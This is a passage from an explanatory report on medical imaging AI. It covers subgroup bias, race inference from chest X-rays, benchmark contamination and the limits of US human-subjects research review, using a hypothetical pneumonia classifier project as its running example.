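*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports no gap between sexes or age groups on the NIH images after correcting for the number of tests. It could not examine race because the NIH dataset does not record it. The pneumonia team cannot assume that its classifier will behave like any of these models, so it will have to test it.

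### Models that infer race from images

The classifier could treat patients differently by race even though its only input is an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from the image. When they trained a network on X-rays from one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

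The researchers tried but failed to explain how the networks identified patients' race from medical images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached about 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed information about bone density, and usually did almost as well with one-ninth of the image. Radiologists do not appear to have this ability. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to guess the race of patients in 480 X-rays, and the radiologists did only slightly better than chance.

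Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. However, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models using heart ultrasound predicted age and sex well at more than one institution, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions on that task. Their race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Ultrasound and X-rays are different enough that both sets of results could be right.

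A model that can infer race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built classifiers of eight findings from different layers of RAD-DINO, a network trained on many chest X-rays. They tested the classifiers on a set balanced by group while keeping the share of disease the same. The early layers gave the weakest information about race, yet classifiers built on them had the largest performance gaps between groups.

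Gupta and colleagues used one hospital's data and measured only AUC, so they could not detect gaps caused by thresholds. Their results still suggest that the pneumonia team would learn little by checking whether race is detectable in its classifier. The team should instead measure errors by race, using images with recorded race. Its report on the use of attributes can state that race is not an input but can probably be inferred from X-rays.

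### Biased labels and changes over time

A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if the dataset includes the right mix of people. For example, one algorithm used the cost of patients' care to judge how much care they needed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that correcting the algorithm would have raised the share of Black patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

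The pneumonia team faces an equivalent risk with its labels. Suppose radiologists at the source hospital wrote "possible infection" more often for some patients than for others, and the software counted only firm diagnoses. The classifier would learn to miss pneumonia in the patients with vaguer reports, and a test with the same labels would count those misses as correct. The team could have radiologists relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the original reports. Follow-up CT scans, where they exist, would be better evidence.

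A dataset can also become less representative over time. MIMIC-CXR ends in 2016 and NIH released its images in 2017, so neither includes anyone with COVID-19, which caused much of the pneumonia seen from 2020. New scanners, vaccines and treatments can also change what X-rays look like or who has them. Alderman and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests because the groups at risk can change too.

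### Test images that a model has already seen

Testing a model on images used to train it can overestimate how well it will do on new patients. Many teams start from a published network, which may have been trained on their test images. For example, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, RAD-DINO's published list of training images includes 114,625 of the 125,992 chest X-rays (91%) in that study's test set. RAD-DINO was trained without disease labels, and the study's main results held when the researchers left it out. Gupta and colleagues tested RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR, one of the datasets on the list, so some of their test images were probably in its training data too.

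Most developers do not publish such lists. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried to determine without them whether several models that answer questions about medical images had trained on public test sets. One method shuffles the test questions 10,000 times. A model that did not train on the test should do equally well with any order, so if it does better with the published order, that suggests it did train on the test.

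On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA test, this method flagged all five models that Xu and colleagues examined, but not BLIP-2, an older general model unlikely to have trained on medical questions. On three other tests, further checks supported only one result. Two other methods were unreliable because they flagged BLIP-2 as well as the others.

Xu and colleagues also compared the test images with 1.85 million published medical figures. For one test, about a fifth of the images had a very close match. When they looked at the 20 closest pairs, they found similar views of different patients and at most one possible duplicate. A person therefore needs to check the pairs that software flags.

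Removing shared patients may not be enough either. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) covers models that read microscope slides of tissue. Their training collections and several popular tests both drew on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive. Many of the patients and an even larger share of the hospitals appeared in both, which inflated the scores of several published models. A model can learn how a particular hospital prepares or scans its slides, which doesn't help it read slides from other hospitals.

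Even a small overlap between training and test data can matter. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a well-known set of everyday photographs in which 3.3% of the test images duplicated training images. Removing the duplicates changed which models ranked highest. The paper also cites a review of more than 2,000 papers on COVID-19 imaging that found no model fit for clinical use. Duplicated and recombined public datasets were among the recurring causes.

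If the pneumonia team starts from a published network, it should check whether the network's list of training data includes the team's two datasets. If there is no list, the team should assume that the network was trained on them. The safest test uses unpublished X-rays that a hospital took after the developer released the network. These cannot have been in the training data, and if they come from a community hospital, they also match the intended use.

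### Reporting gaps and planning for them

The team will probably have good evidence for some groups and little for others, so it should report the number of cases and the margin of error for each group, with separate results for each hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports a significant AUC gap by race in 40 of 117 models on pooled data from two hospitals, but in none of them within either hospital. The racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like one between races.

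The table should also have a row for patients whose race is "unknown", because Alderman and colleagues recommend that developers check whether the data's limitations affect these patients differently. The team should cite earlier assessments of its datasets, including the finding that networks trained on the NIH images missed more disease in people over 80.

For each remaining risk, Alderman and colleagues want developers to explain what it could mean for patients and how they will monitor and reduce it. If the team has only 20 pneumonia cases in people over 80, it could pay for more images, exclude people over 80 from the intended use, or sell the classifier with a warning and collect results from its customers. Excluding these patients would be honest but would deny the tool to some of those who need it most. A warning works only if doctors see it, so it should appear beside the result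 and not just in the manual.

A community hospital that X-rays 10,000 emergency patients a year, with the same 5% share and 8% prevalence, would need nearly five years to record 196 pneumonias in one group. Ten such hospitals could do it in six months. The team should therefore agree with its first customers, before the sale, to pool their results. It should also decide what sensitivity would make it withdraw the classifier for that group. Until the pooled results are available, the entry for the group might read: "Sensitivity 85% (95% interval 64% to 95%), based on 20 pneumonias from one hospital."

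## What the rules leave unreviewed, and proposals for change

The pneumonia team can now report how well its classifier works for each group of patients, but no research rule required it to check. Research review in the United States focuses on the people whose data are studied. Once the source hospitals had removed the identifiers, the project had no human subjects under the Common Rule, so the rule did not require the university to send it to a review board. The classifier's mistakes will affect other patients, at the hospitals that buy it, and the Common Rule does not cover them.

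Suppose 100 community hospitals buy the classifier and each X-rays 10,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 8% have pneumonia. A group that makes up 5% of those patients would have 40 cases of pneumonia a year at each hospital and 4,000 in total. If the classifier finds 75% of the group's cases and 85% of everyone else's, it misses 400 more of the group's cases a year than it would at the 85% rate, though doctors would catch some of these.

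The people whose images are used for training face a much smaller risk. At the rate El Emam and colleagues reported for health data that met HIPAA's standard, attackers would identify about four people in a dataset the size of the NIH chest X-ray collection. Both figures are rough, but the Common Rule's test for review depends only on the risk of re-identification.

### The ban on weighing long-range effects

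Even if an IRB reviewed the project, it might ignore the hospitals' future patients. Under 46.111(a)(2), a board checks that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same provision, "the IRB should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy, as research risks.

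This test excludes future patients because they are not subjects and because a mistake by the finished classifier is an effect of applying what the study found. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, conclude that IRBs protect human subjects but not human society. SACHRP expected most boards to read the clause as stopping them from considering group harm, meaning harm to people because they belong to a group, whether or not their own records were in the data. It gave profiling and the reinforcement of existing bias as examples.

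A board may count benefits to society as part of the importance of the knowledge. It can credit the project with helping doctors find pneumonia across the country, but it cannot treat the possibility that the classifier could miss more pneumonia in patients over 80 as a risk. SACHRP objected to this imbalance and pointed out the same one in consent forms, which must describe benefits to participants "or to others" but only risks to participants.

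The ban reasonably stops board members from blocking a study of prison sentences or vaccine mandates out of fear of how politicians would use the results. Board members also have no special ability to predict such effects. But the case for the ban is weaker for a product. The pneumonia team has stated which patients its classifier is for and can measure how often it misses disease in each group before any hospital buys it. Harm this close and measurable is arguably not "long-range", though SACHRP did not expect many boards to take that view.

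An IRB could also raise representativeness when it weighs a study's benefits. If the team tests its classifier only on patients unlike the intended ones, hospitals learn less of value from the study. Nothing in 46.111(a)(2) prevents an IRB from saying so, but this helps only if the project reaches one. A team that sought IRB review under the FDA's rules would meet the same ban on counting long-range effects as research risks, in 21 CFR 56.111(a)(2).

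### SACHRP's criticism of exemption 4

SACHRP's 2022 recommendations on AI also criticised exemption 4, which covers secondary research on identifiable information. The committee described exemptions as a balance between the common good of new knowledge and people's control over their information. The committee did not think the balance was necessarily wrong, but the government had struck it before AI and very large datasets were common. As a result, SACHRP concluded, much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

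It gave several reasons. Patients cannot get care without the hospital creating a record, so they have no real choice about becoming a source of data. Researchers can re-identify patients by combining datasets. The people who assemble a dataset are usually not the people who later train a model on it, so developers may not know who is missing from the data.

SACHRP had approved a blunter version three months earlier. *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called the use of exemption 4 "particularly problematic" when it relied on de-identified medical records. The October text drops that phrase and instead explains how people could be harmed.

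Neither version makes clear that a team that receives only de-identified records does not normally need exemption 4. The pneumonia project could still go ahead if HHS abolished the exemption. Researchers who use the exemption to take anonymous notes from named charts are at least forbidden to re-identify anyone, but the Common Rule places no such duty on the pneumonia team. SACHRP's criticism therefore applies even more strongly to projects that do not need the exemption.

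In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that policymakers consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers use identifiable private information in secondary research to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to that research. The service did not recommend an answer. Its question concerns only the people in identifiable data, so it leaves out those in de-identified data and the patients on whom hospitals later use the AI.

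### Who checks representativeness

If a project does not count as human-subjects research, nobody has the job of checking whom the data represent. The university's human-subjects office decides only whether the Common Rule applies. NIH's inclusion policy does not cover such projects. The FDA may ask for results by subgroup, but only when a company applies to sell a device, and many predictive tools never go through FDA review.

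For example, the ethics statement in Flamholz and colleagues' obesity study addresses whether the people in the records were human subjects, but not whether they resembled the people the model is meant for.

The 125 studies that Gibson and colleagues traced to two Kaggle tables are stronger evidence. The tables have no traceable source, so nobody could have given reviewers a good answer about whom the patients represented. Reviewers either did not ask or accepted a bad answer.

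These cases show that unsuitable data can get through, but not how often. Some teams check their data carefully without a board telling them to, as Adu Bonsu did by testing on a second database. To measure the gap directly, someone would have to sample projects that universities had found not to be human-subjects research and find out what checks each one received. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

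### Proposals and their reach

Reformers have proposed several remedies. The table shows whether each would reach the pneumonia project.

| Proposal | Reviewer | Would it cover the pneumonia project? | Could it consider future patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of identifiability | IRB | Partly, though the training images would probably be exempt | Not as a research risk |
| Review by use | Ethics committee | Yes | Only if the ban on long-range effects did not apply |
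| Ethics and Society Review | Panel working with a funder | Only if the team's funder adopted it | Yes |
| Community engagement | Patients and community representatives | Only if someone organised it | Yes |
| Review by journals and conferences | Editors and peer reviewers | If the team published | Yes, but after the work was done |

### A new definition of identifiability

SACHRP urged HHS to carry out the overdue re-examination of what "identifiable" means. It also asked whether identifiability is still a useful way to decide where protection ends. By combining large datasets, a researcher can infer private facts about a person without learning their name. SACHRP asked whether this lets researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules.

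Some technical methods make anonymity more robust, but SACHRP noted that they are complex and often make the data less useful. It doubted that researchers would adopt them unless regulators required it.

A broader definition of identifiable information would probably not lead a board to review the pneumonia project's training. If the departments decided that chest X-rays are identifiable because software can match two images of the same patient, the project would have human subjects. But anyone can download the training images, so their use would probably be exempt from board review under the part of exemption 4 that covers publicly available information. The finding would change from "not human-subjects research" to "exempt".

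The 5,000 test images come from a source that checks its users, so it is less clear that the images are publicly available. If they are not, an IRB might have to review the test. SACHRP expected boards reviewing such studies to concentrate on privacy and the equitable selection of subjects. A board considering equitable selection could ask why all the patients came from one hospital. But equitable selection mainly concerns who bears the burdens of research, and patients whose old X-rays are reused bear very few.

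A new definition would therefore better protect the people in a dataset but do little for anyone else. It would also be expensive, because universities would have to classify every project that reuses medical images. The government dropped a similar idea for biospecimens in 2017 after researchers objected.

### Review by use

Reviewers could instead consider how a study's results will be used. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* proposes that an ethics committee review any research that could have consequences for people, animals, the economy or the environment, whatever its methods. A government may close schools because of an epidemic model, even if the model uses no patient records. Similarly, the harm from medical AI comes from using the model, not from obtaining the data.

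As written, the proposal would cover nearly all research, since almost any study could affect the economy. A committee could not review that much work well. A workable version would need a narrower criterion, such as whether the output is intended for use in decisions about patients. The pneumonia team would meet that criterion from the start because it hopes to sell its classifier to hospitals.

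Developers could avoid this trigger by publishing a model "for research only" and leaving a hospital to adopt it later. A second review at adoption would close that gap, but the hospital would have to organise it, often without knowing how the developer built the model. The three-stage framework by Eto and colleagues already resembles review by use, since boards that follow it apply more scrutiny as software gets nearer to patients.

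An ordinary IRB doing this review under the Common Rule would still be barred from weighing long-range effects. HHS would have to amend 46.111(a)(2), perhaps by exempting from that ban effects that a developer intends or can measure in advance, or give the task to a different body.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has run a different kind of body since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) relies on grant money instead of regulation. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs grant competitions and does not release the money until the researchers have completed the review. It works like this:

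1. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal describing the main risks to society and to groups within it, and how the design of the study will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of each proposal and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics reads the statements. Its members have come from medicine, computer science, philosophy, history, sociology and several other fields.
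4. The panel comments, raises risks the applicants missed, and may suggest new collaborators or changes to the design. The researchers reply, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision.

The panel wants researchers to find the important risks before they settle on their data and methods, but it does not expect them to remove every risk.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent questions back to all applicants for large grants and to 29% of those for small seed grants. Harm to minority groups and representation in data were among the issues it raised most often. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

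By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Staff recorded bias as a risk in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. They recorded erosion of privacy, the main concern of the rules on de-identified data, in 45%.

Researchers on one project aimed to build a tool for diagnosing certain cancers. They and the panel discussed whether insurers might use it to deny claims, and whether existing racial and economic differences in cancer care would carry over into the model. If the project had been found to have no human subjects, the discussion would have ended before either question came up.

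The results are encouraging but do not show that the review leads to better tools. The 80% figure counts projects in which somebody raised the risk of bias, not projects with biased data, and it includes work on education and other subjects. Researchers who hope for more money from the institute have a reason to speak well of its procedures, although the interviewers came from outside the ESR and the funding programme. More than two in five researchers did not say the process had influenced their design.

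HAI could get better evidence by randomly assigning proposals to the ordinary process or the ESR, then checking how many teams in each group tested their models on the intended patients.

This timing would help the pneumonia team, because a panel could ask why volunteers at a research hospital are a fair substitute for emergency patients, and the team could then budget for X-rays from community hospitals before training a model. But the team has an NIH grant, so it would face such a panel only if NIH set one up.

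Stanford HAI suggested a simpler version to the NSF, which already requires applicants to describe how their work would benefit society. The NSF could also ask about possible harms and add one or two reviewers to its existing panels to judge the answers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that funders would have to ask about harms explicitly, because their criteria usually refer to public benefit and so give applicants little reason to mention harms.

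SACHRP made a similar proposal for HHS. It recommended formal guidance to have officials consider the expected benefits and harms to groups when they decide which AI projects to fund. A funder can do this without changing the Common Rule, because 46.111(a)(2) restricts only IRBs. Of the proposals, this one has the fewest legal obstacles, and it has some evidence from practice.

The main weakness of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is scale. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences article *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, ESR co-founder David Magnus calls this the biggest challenge. Stanford has a large faculty to draw on and has reviewed about 40 proposals a year, while NIH supports tens of thousands of projects. A review tied to grants also misses companies that fund their own research, although some have set up their own reviews.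 Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013 that considers communities and societies as well as individuals.

### Community engagement

Meeder and Doerr, who called de-identification a performance, want review boards to find out what affected communities would accept. SACHRP asked HHS to set up forums where groups likely to be affected by AI research could discuss how to protect their interests, with the aim of eventually producing guidance.

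This works best for a community that has recognised leaders. Native American tribes are sovereign, and federal rules allow them to adapt the Common Rule for their own members, so a tribe can refuse research that its members object to. SACHRP noted that many other groups feel equally strongly about their shared values but have no such powers. It admitted that no way of including them was likely to satisfy everyone, but did not consider that a reason not to try.

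It is harder to say who could speak for the patients in the pneumonia project. The team cannot consult the 30,000 people whose images it used for training because it does not know who they are. Nobody represents adults over 80 who arrive at an emergency department with a cough. But the team could ask a few community hospitals to put it in touch with their patient advisory groups.

Those groups could help the team decide how to respond to its classifier's sensitivity, such as whether to exclude people over 80 or sell the classifier with a warning, although they could not measure that sensitivity themselves. They might also raise harms that error rates would not show. SACHRP mentions one, that AI tools may draw attention and public money away from the underlying causes of disease. For example, a county might buy software to detect pneumonia instead of repairing the damp housing that makes people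 ill.

### Review by conferences and journals

Journal editors and conference organisers already decide what to publish, and their decisions can affect companies that the Common Rule does not reach. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* proposes that journals publish original research only if an ethics committee reviewed it beforehand. NeurIPS could add a question to the checklist that Trinh and colleagues filled in, asking who is in the data and whom the model is for. Researchers who answered "N/A" on human subjects would still have to answer that question.

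Bernstein and colleagues consider such requirements worthwhile but too late, because authors answer them after they have chosen their data and trained their model. If a reviewer then objects to the pneumonia team's training set, the team will almost certainly add a sentence about limitations rather than start again. Journals are also slow to act on bad data they have already published, as the few retractions over the two Kaggle tables show.

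Reviewing datasets when their makers release them would save effort. Thousands of teams may use one collection of chest X-rays, and a single careful check of its origin, labels, licence and documentation would serve them all. NIH's proposal on access controls, in the Federal Register (2025), includes a limited version of this. Institutions would have to review the risk before sharing certain data openly with participants' consent, but they would not have to consider whom the data represent.

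Even a thorough review of a dataset could not determine whether it is representative, because that depends on the intended use. A reviewer at release could require the makers to describe the patients properly, but someone would still have to compare that description with the patients each product is meant for.

### The case against more review

More review takes time, and HHS argues that the existing system is already too slow. In June 2026 it announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of plans to speed up clinical research. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarises the department's evidence. Getting from the first formal meeting with the FDA to the first patient in a US trial can take well over a year, while Australian trials begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits the final protocol. China overtook the United States in share of early-stage trials in 2021 and in total registered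 trials in 2024.

These comparisons are weak evidence about reusing data because they concern experimental treatments, where reviewers have much more to check than they would for a set of old X-rays. The American and Australian figures are also measured from different starting points, since a company may meet the FDA long before it has a final protocol. But the comparisons show that delay can send research elsewhere, and software is easier to move than a clinical trial. If American boards took six months to review every model, some developers would train theirs in another country and sell the result to American hospitals.

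Delay can also harm patients. If the classifier helps doctors find pneumonias they would otherwise miss, doctors will miss some of these cases during every month spent waiting for a committee. Opponents of review can fairly ask its supporters to count these cases alongside the 400 in the earlier example.

Many boards lack the expertise to judge these questions. Few have anyone who would notice that 20 pneumonia cases are too few to measure sensitivity. The Common Rule allows boards to invite outside experts, but a small hospital may not know whom to ask. SACHRP worried that leaving group harm to individual institutions would create a patchwork in which better-protected people benefit at the expense of others. A weak review can also be worse than none if a hospital treats IRB approval as a reason to buy a classifier.

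Bernstein and colleagues also argue that complex regulations can turn review into "ethical window dressing", in which staff complete the paperwork without changing the research. They see it as an advantage that the ESR has no regulations to follow and can change its process as it learns.

Many patients also want researchers to use their data, and hundreds of thousands of people have volunteered for All of Us and UK Biobank. This is a good argument against making data harder to get, but not against checking representativeness, because people who share their records to help other patients have every reason to want the resulting tool to work for those patients. A reviewer concerned about representativeness would usually ask a team to use data from more people.

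The objections about cost and expertise are stronger, but they apply more to some proposals than to others. Adding a few questions to grant applications would cost little, and the reviewers could come from anywhere in the country. Sending every project that uses de-identified data to a local IRB would cost far more, and under the current rules the boards could not treat harm to future patients as a risk.

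### HHS's planned revision of the Common Rule

HHS is planning to change the Common Rule, mainly to reduce the work involved in following it. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the planned rule, "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight" (RIN 0937-AA16), at the "Proposed Rule Stage", which comes before HHS asks for public comments on a draft.

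HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the revision under "Eliminating Unnecessary Administrative Expenses and Rent-Seeking Practices". HHS says it aims to keep protections for human subjects while reducing burden and ambiguity for investigators, IRBs and institutions. It says possible changes could include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for certain low-risk research, and more flexibility over very small changes to a study's plan.

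Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports more detail from the agenda entry. HHS wants to clarify the term "undue influence", which concerns pressure on people to take part in research, and to make the rule fit health systems that combine research and quality improvement with everyday care. HHS acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. The entry does not include the text of the new exemptions, so nobody outside the department can yet tell which studies would qualify.

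Some critics expect a serious loss of protection. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, sees the plan as an attack on informed consent for the benefit of industry. Blizovsky notes that the published plan does not show that HHS will free all clinical trials from oversight or end consent requirements. Blizovsky's reading is the better one until HHS publishes a draft.

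Gill also quotes HHS's argument that "the current regulatory framework no longer reflects the realities of modern research". HHS thinks that old procedures are holding research back. SACHRP said much the same about the framework in 2022, but it thought that new methods had left people with too little protection.

The Common Rule item in HHS's statement of priorities does not mention secondary use of data, identifiability or AI. The plan could still affect secondary use, because exemption 4 is one of the exemptions HHS might widen. If a radiologist on the pneumonia team held the key to coded test images, the project might currently need IRB review, but a broader exemption for low-risk research could remove that requirement. The change would not affect the original version of the project, which the Common Rule already does not cover.

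HHS now has fewer people to work on the alternatives. It ended SACHRP in March 2025, so the committee that made the 2022 recommendations can no longer press for them. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that OHRP, which oversees the Common Rule, shrank to about 10 staff in 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job that July after six months. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study provisions of the revised Common Rule.

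When HHS publishes its draft, researchers who reuse medical data should check whether it changes the definition of a human subject in 46.102(e), exemption 4 in 46.104(d)(4), or the ban on weighing long-range effects in 46.111(a)(2). Federal departments normally take public comments before making such a rule final, so people who want IRBs to consider future patients could ask HHS to amend 46.111(a)(2).
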